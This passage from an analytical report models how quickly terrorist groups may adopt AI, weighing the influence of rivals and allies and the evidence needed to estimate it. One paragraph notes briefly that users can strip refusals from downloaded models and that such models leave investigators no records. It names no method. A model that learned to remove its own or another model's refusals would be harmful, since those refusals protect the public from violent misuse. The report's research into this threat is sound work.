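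Both forecasts leave room for surprise. Broekaert and Clarke set aside foreseeable but unlikely disasters, such as an attack by dozens or hundreds of drones at once, which past adoption patterns cannot predict. Earlier forecasts in this field have erred in both directions. Broekaert and Clarke say analysts overestimated the threat from virtual reality. They also quote Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who says that he and many others dismissed early concerns about drones because they imagined terrorists flying aircraft like America's own. CSIS expects less skilled attackers to become modestly more competent, but expects no dramatic increase in sophisticated attacks.

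### Stronger, cheaper and downloadable models

AI models have become much more capable since 2023 and 2024, when most of the known use by violent groups took place, and a given level of ability now costs far less. People can also download many models. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models on Hugging Face, a popular sharing site, on May 26, 2026. Many are variants of one another, but the best are only months behind the leading commercial products.

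In the adoption rule, cheaper tools lower the cost F and better ones lower the chance of failure p, so the base rate should rise for all groups. At a base rate of 0.10 a month, a group without an ally would wait a median of 6.9 months. A rival term of +0.03 would shorten the wait to 5.3 months, and one of −0.01 would lengthen it to 7.7. Rivalry that could change the wait by years in 2023 would change it by about two months at this base rate. The rival term may also change, since a more reliable tool gives groups less reason to fear an embarrassing failure. Rivalry may soon influence how groups use AI more than when they start.

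Downloadable models also leave less evidence, because no company keeps a record that investigators could later obtain. Broekaert and Clarke report that users of the Islamic State's main chat server were already discussing this advantage in April 2026. They note that such models are often much weaker than the leading ones, but still good enough for many of the tasks terrorists want to do. Developers can refuse requests made to their own services, but users can remove the refusals from a downloaded model. Forecasters should expect cases to take longer to surface, and more of them never to surface, while the number of users grows.

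### Estimating the rival term

Estimating the effect of rivals' AI use on adoption would require monthly records for groups that could have adopted AI, including those that did not. The records would need to show when each group began using AI repeatedly, when its allies and rivals did, and when it learned of its rivals' use, along with its money, its contacts with trainers and the pressure it faced from the state. An event history model like the one Braun and Genkin used for suicide bombing could then compare groups in the same month, so that the effect of a new product on all groups would not be counted as imitation.

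The main obstacle is the small number of cases. If researchers followed equal numbers of groups with and without a rival that uses AI, they would need about 37 dated adoptions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that such a rival raises the adoption rate from 0.02 to 0.05. They would need about 65 to have the same chance of detecting that it lowers the rate from 0.02 to 0.01. Public evidence gives even approximate dates for only two or three groups.

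Older technologies could supply a first estimate of how rivalry affects adoption. The 41 adopters of suicide bombing in Horowitz's data would be just enough to detect the larger effect, if someone added monthly data on each group's rivals and allies. Armed drones would be a closer comparison to AI, since groups can buy both off the shelf. For AI, the best new evidence would come from groups without allies. In the additive example, such a group is four times as likely to adopt within a year of its rival with a rival term of +0.03 as with one of −0.01. For a group whose ally already uses AI, the ratio is only 1.4, so its behaviour is weak evidence about rivalry.

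Until such data exist, a forecaster can treat the rival term as unknown. If +0.03, zero and −0.01 are equally likely, a group whose rival has just adopted AI has an average 26 percent chance of following within a year, compared with 21 percent if the forecaster ignores the rival. If the group also has an ally that already uses AI, the figures are 59 and 57 percent. Knowing about the rival therefore changes the forecast by 2 to 5 points, while knowing about the ally changes it by more than 30. On present evidence, a forecaster with limited time should find out which groups are training others before studying rivalries.

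The forecast should also state a deadline and what would count as being right. In a 2021 United Nations survey of 27 experts that Kempkey and colleagues cite, 44 percent called malicious use of AI for terrorism very likely and the rest somewhat likely. Because these answers had no deadline, no later event could have proved them wrong. A forecaster could instead give the chance that a named group will be using AI repeatedly by the end of 2027, and a separate, lower chance that the public will know about it by then.
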